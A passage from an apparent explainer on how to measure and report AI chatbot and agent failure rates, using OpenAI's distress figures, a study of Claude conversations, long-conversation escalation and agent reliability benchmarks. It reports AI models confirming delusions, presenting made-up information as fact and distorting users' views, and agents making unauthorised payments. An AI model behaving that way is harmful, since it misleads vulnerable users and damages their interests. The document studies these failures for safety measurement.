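| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

The share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that do, because one user sends many messages. For emotional attachment, the ratio is five. The two suicide figures can't be compared this way because the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the user figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent.

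Converting a rate per message into a share of users requires the average number of messages per user, which OpenAI's post doesn't give. Suppose it is 21 a week. If signs of psychosis or mania were spread at random over all messages, about 0.21% of users would show them in a given week. The reported share is 0.07%, so these users would send an average of about three such messages each. A reader who multiplied the rate per message by a person's weekly messages would overestimate the number of affected users about threefold.

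The numbers in the last column are rough because they are based on shares from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially. The rows also overlap, because one person can show several signs, so their sum is too high. The yearly share can't be calculated from the weekly share alone. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%, but if they were different people each week, it would be 7.8%.

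Classifier errors matter a great deal at such low rates. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a share of 0.01%, the same as the reported share for psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

These figures count people in distress and do not show how often ChatGPT answered them badly. The post reports that the share of unsatisfactory answers fell by 65% to 80% after an update, but it doesn't give the share in real traffic before or after. In a test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standard. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so it would be wrong to apply the remaining 9% to 1.8 million people and report 162,000 failures a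 week. To estimate the real number, a reader would need the failure rate in ordinary conversations with people in distress. If 1% of those 1.8 million people received a harmful answer each week, 18,000 people would be affected.

### A rate per conversation

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to measuring failures. They searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment, in which the model might leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest, so that nobody had to read users' messages.

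| What the study counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted view | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken actions against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of severe vulnerability in the user | about 0.3% |

The first row covers conversations in which the model, for example, confirmed a delusion or presented made-up information as fact. Sharma and colleagues calculate that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of these. The last row, like OpenAI's figures, describes the user's condition rather than a failure of the model.

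The researchers looked for signs of actual distortion in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing the second row by the first, which gives 63%, does not give the share of severe cases that led to actual distortion. They also regard the figures for actual distortion as lower bounds, since someone who acts on bad advice may never return to the chat to mention it.

Privacy rules limited the study to single conversations, so it can't show how many people are affected. If every conversation carried the same independent 0.076% risk of being a severe case, someone who has one conversation a day would have a 24% chance of at least one severe case in a year. If the severe cases all came from a few people whose every conversation was severe, only 0.076% of these daily users would be affected.

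The results suggest that the risk differs widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations and pulled the average down, so the average is a poor guide for someone who mainly asks for relationship advice.

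User complaints would be a poor substitute for such measurements, because in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than usual.

### Failures in long conversations

The 7% also assumes that failures are independent, but in a long conversation one harmful answer often makes the next more likely. Sharma and colleagues looked at groups of conversations in which Claude might distort the user's view of reality, and found that most of the groups got worse as the conversations went on. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which used simulated users, also found that concerning behaviour increased with the number of turns, although some conversations recovered.

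Suppose harmful answers come in runs of ten, each within a single conversation. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful on average, someone who has 7,300 exchanges a year has a 0.7% chance of getting any harmful answers that year, compared with 7% if harmful answers occurred independently. But anyone who gets one gets ten, and ten answers that confirm the same delusion may do much more damage than ten mistakes on different subjects.

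Harmful conversations may also last longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. The romantic messages may not have caused the extra length, but the correlation means that the people with the most exposure may also have the riskiest conversations.

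A test that scores only the first answer misses failures that appear later in the conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 real conversations that began without a problem and went wrong within five turns. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that some warning signs are spread over several conversations. It also reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without the starting rate, users can't tell how often the model still fails, because the rate of safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

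Developers should therefore publish rates by age group, topic and conversation length wherever they have the data. The next table uses invented figures that again average one harmful answer per 100,000 exchanges.

| Position in the conversation | Share of all exchanges | Harmful answers per 100,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 exchanges | 80% | 0.25 |
| 11th to 50th | 15% | 2 |
| After the 50th | 5% | 10 |

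A user who has 20 exchanges a day has a 1.8% chance of getting a harmful answer in a year if they keep to short conversations, and about a 52% chance if they return every day to the same very long conversation. If a group is too small to show any failures, the developer should publish the upper bound on its failure rate instead of zero.

### The risk per task for an agent

An agent may take hundreds of actions to complete one task. If each action has an independent 0.01% chance of a harmful mistake, a task with 200 actions has a 2% chance of at least one. Someone who assigns one such task a week has a 65% chance of at least one harmful mistake in a year.

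The task is often a better unit than the action because it is what the user asks for and can check. A rate per action can also miss failures in which every action looks valid. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and checked the company's records afterwards. Many failed runs had ended normally after valid actions. An agent can use a valid command to update the wrong customer's record. It can also forget to ask for a confirmation, and a count of actions doesn't include actions the agent forgot to take.

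τ-bench's all-attempts rule counts a task as solved only if every repeated run succeeds. In that 2024 test, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in one run but on only 25% in all eight runs, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). Newer models still show large drops in Li and colleagues' test and in two others from autumn 2026, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) and *Incident-Arena* (2026). The last column gives the chance that a model would succeed on every one of the same number of *different* tasks, drawn at random.

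| Test and model | One run | Same task, all runs | Different tasks, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs: Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.0015% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs: Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | 0.004% |
| *Incident-Arena*, 5 runs: GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 33% | 7% |
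| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 27% | 5% |

The two right-hand columns differ because models complete some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. A company that automates one task can test it first and may find that it is among the 47.5% of tasks on which Opus 5 succeeded 20 times out of 20. An office worker who gives the agent 20 different jobs has almost no chance of all of them succeeding, so a high all-runs score would mislead them.

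The ranking of models can also depend on how repeated runs are counted. On the financial tasks, GPT-6 Astra does much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash in a single run but slightly worse over eight. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model completed 19 of 25 banking tasks at least once in eight attempts, but completed none all eight times. A Claude Opus model completed 17 tasks at least once, and six of those all eight times.

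These scores mix harmless failures with harmful ones. An agent that stops and asks for help fails the task, and so does one that refunds the wrong customer. For a safety claim, the developer has to count harmful failures separately.

### What to write on a product page

A product page should name the event, the exposure and the period, and it should count people or tasks, because "99.999% of answers are safe" leaves the user to do the multiplication. With the invented rates by conversation length, a chatbot's page could read:

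> This assistant sometimes gives medical advice that could cause serious injury. Of 100 people who have 20 exchanges a day with it for a year, we expect about 2 to receive such advice if they keep each conversation to 10 exchanges, and about 52 if they mostly continue one very long conversation. These estimates are for version 3, tested in October.

For the agent in the earlier example, it could read:

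> Of 100 tasks with about 200 actions each, we expect about 2 to include a payment that you did not authorise. If you assign one such task a week, you have about a 65% chance of at least one unauthorised payment in a year.
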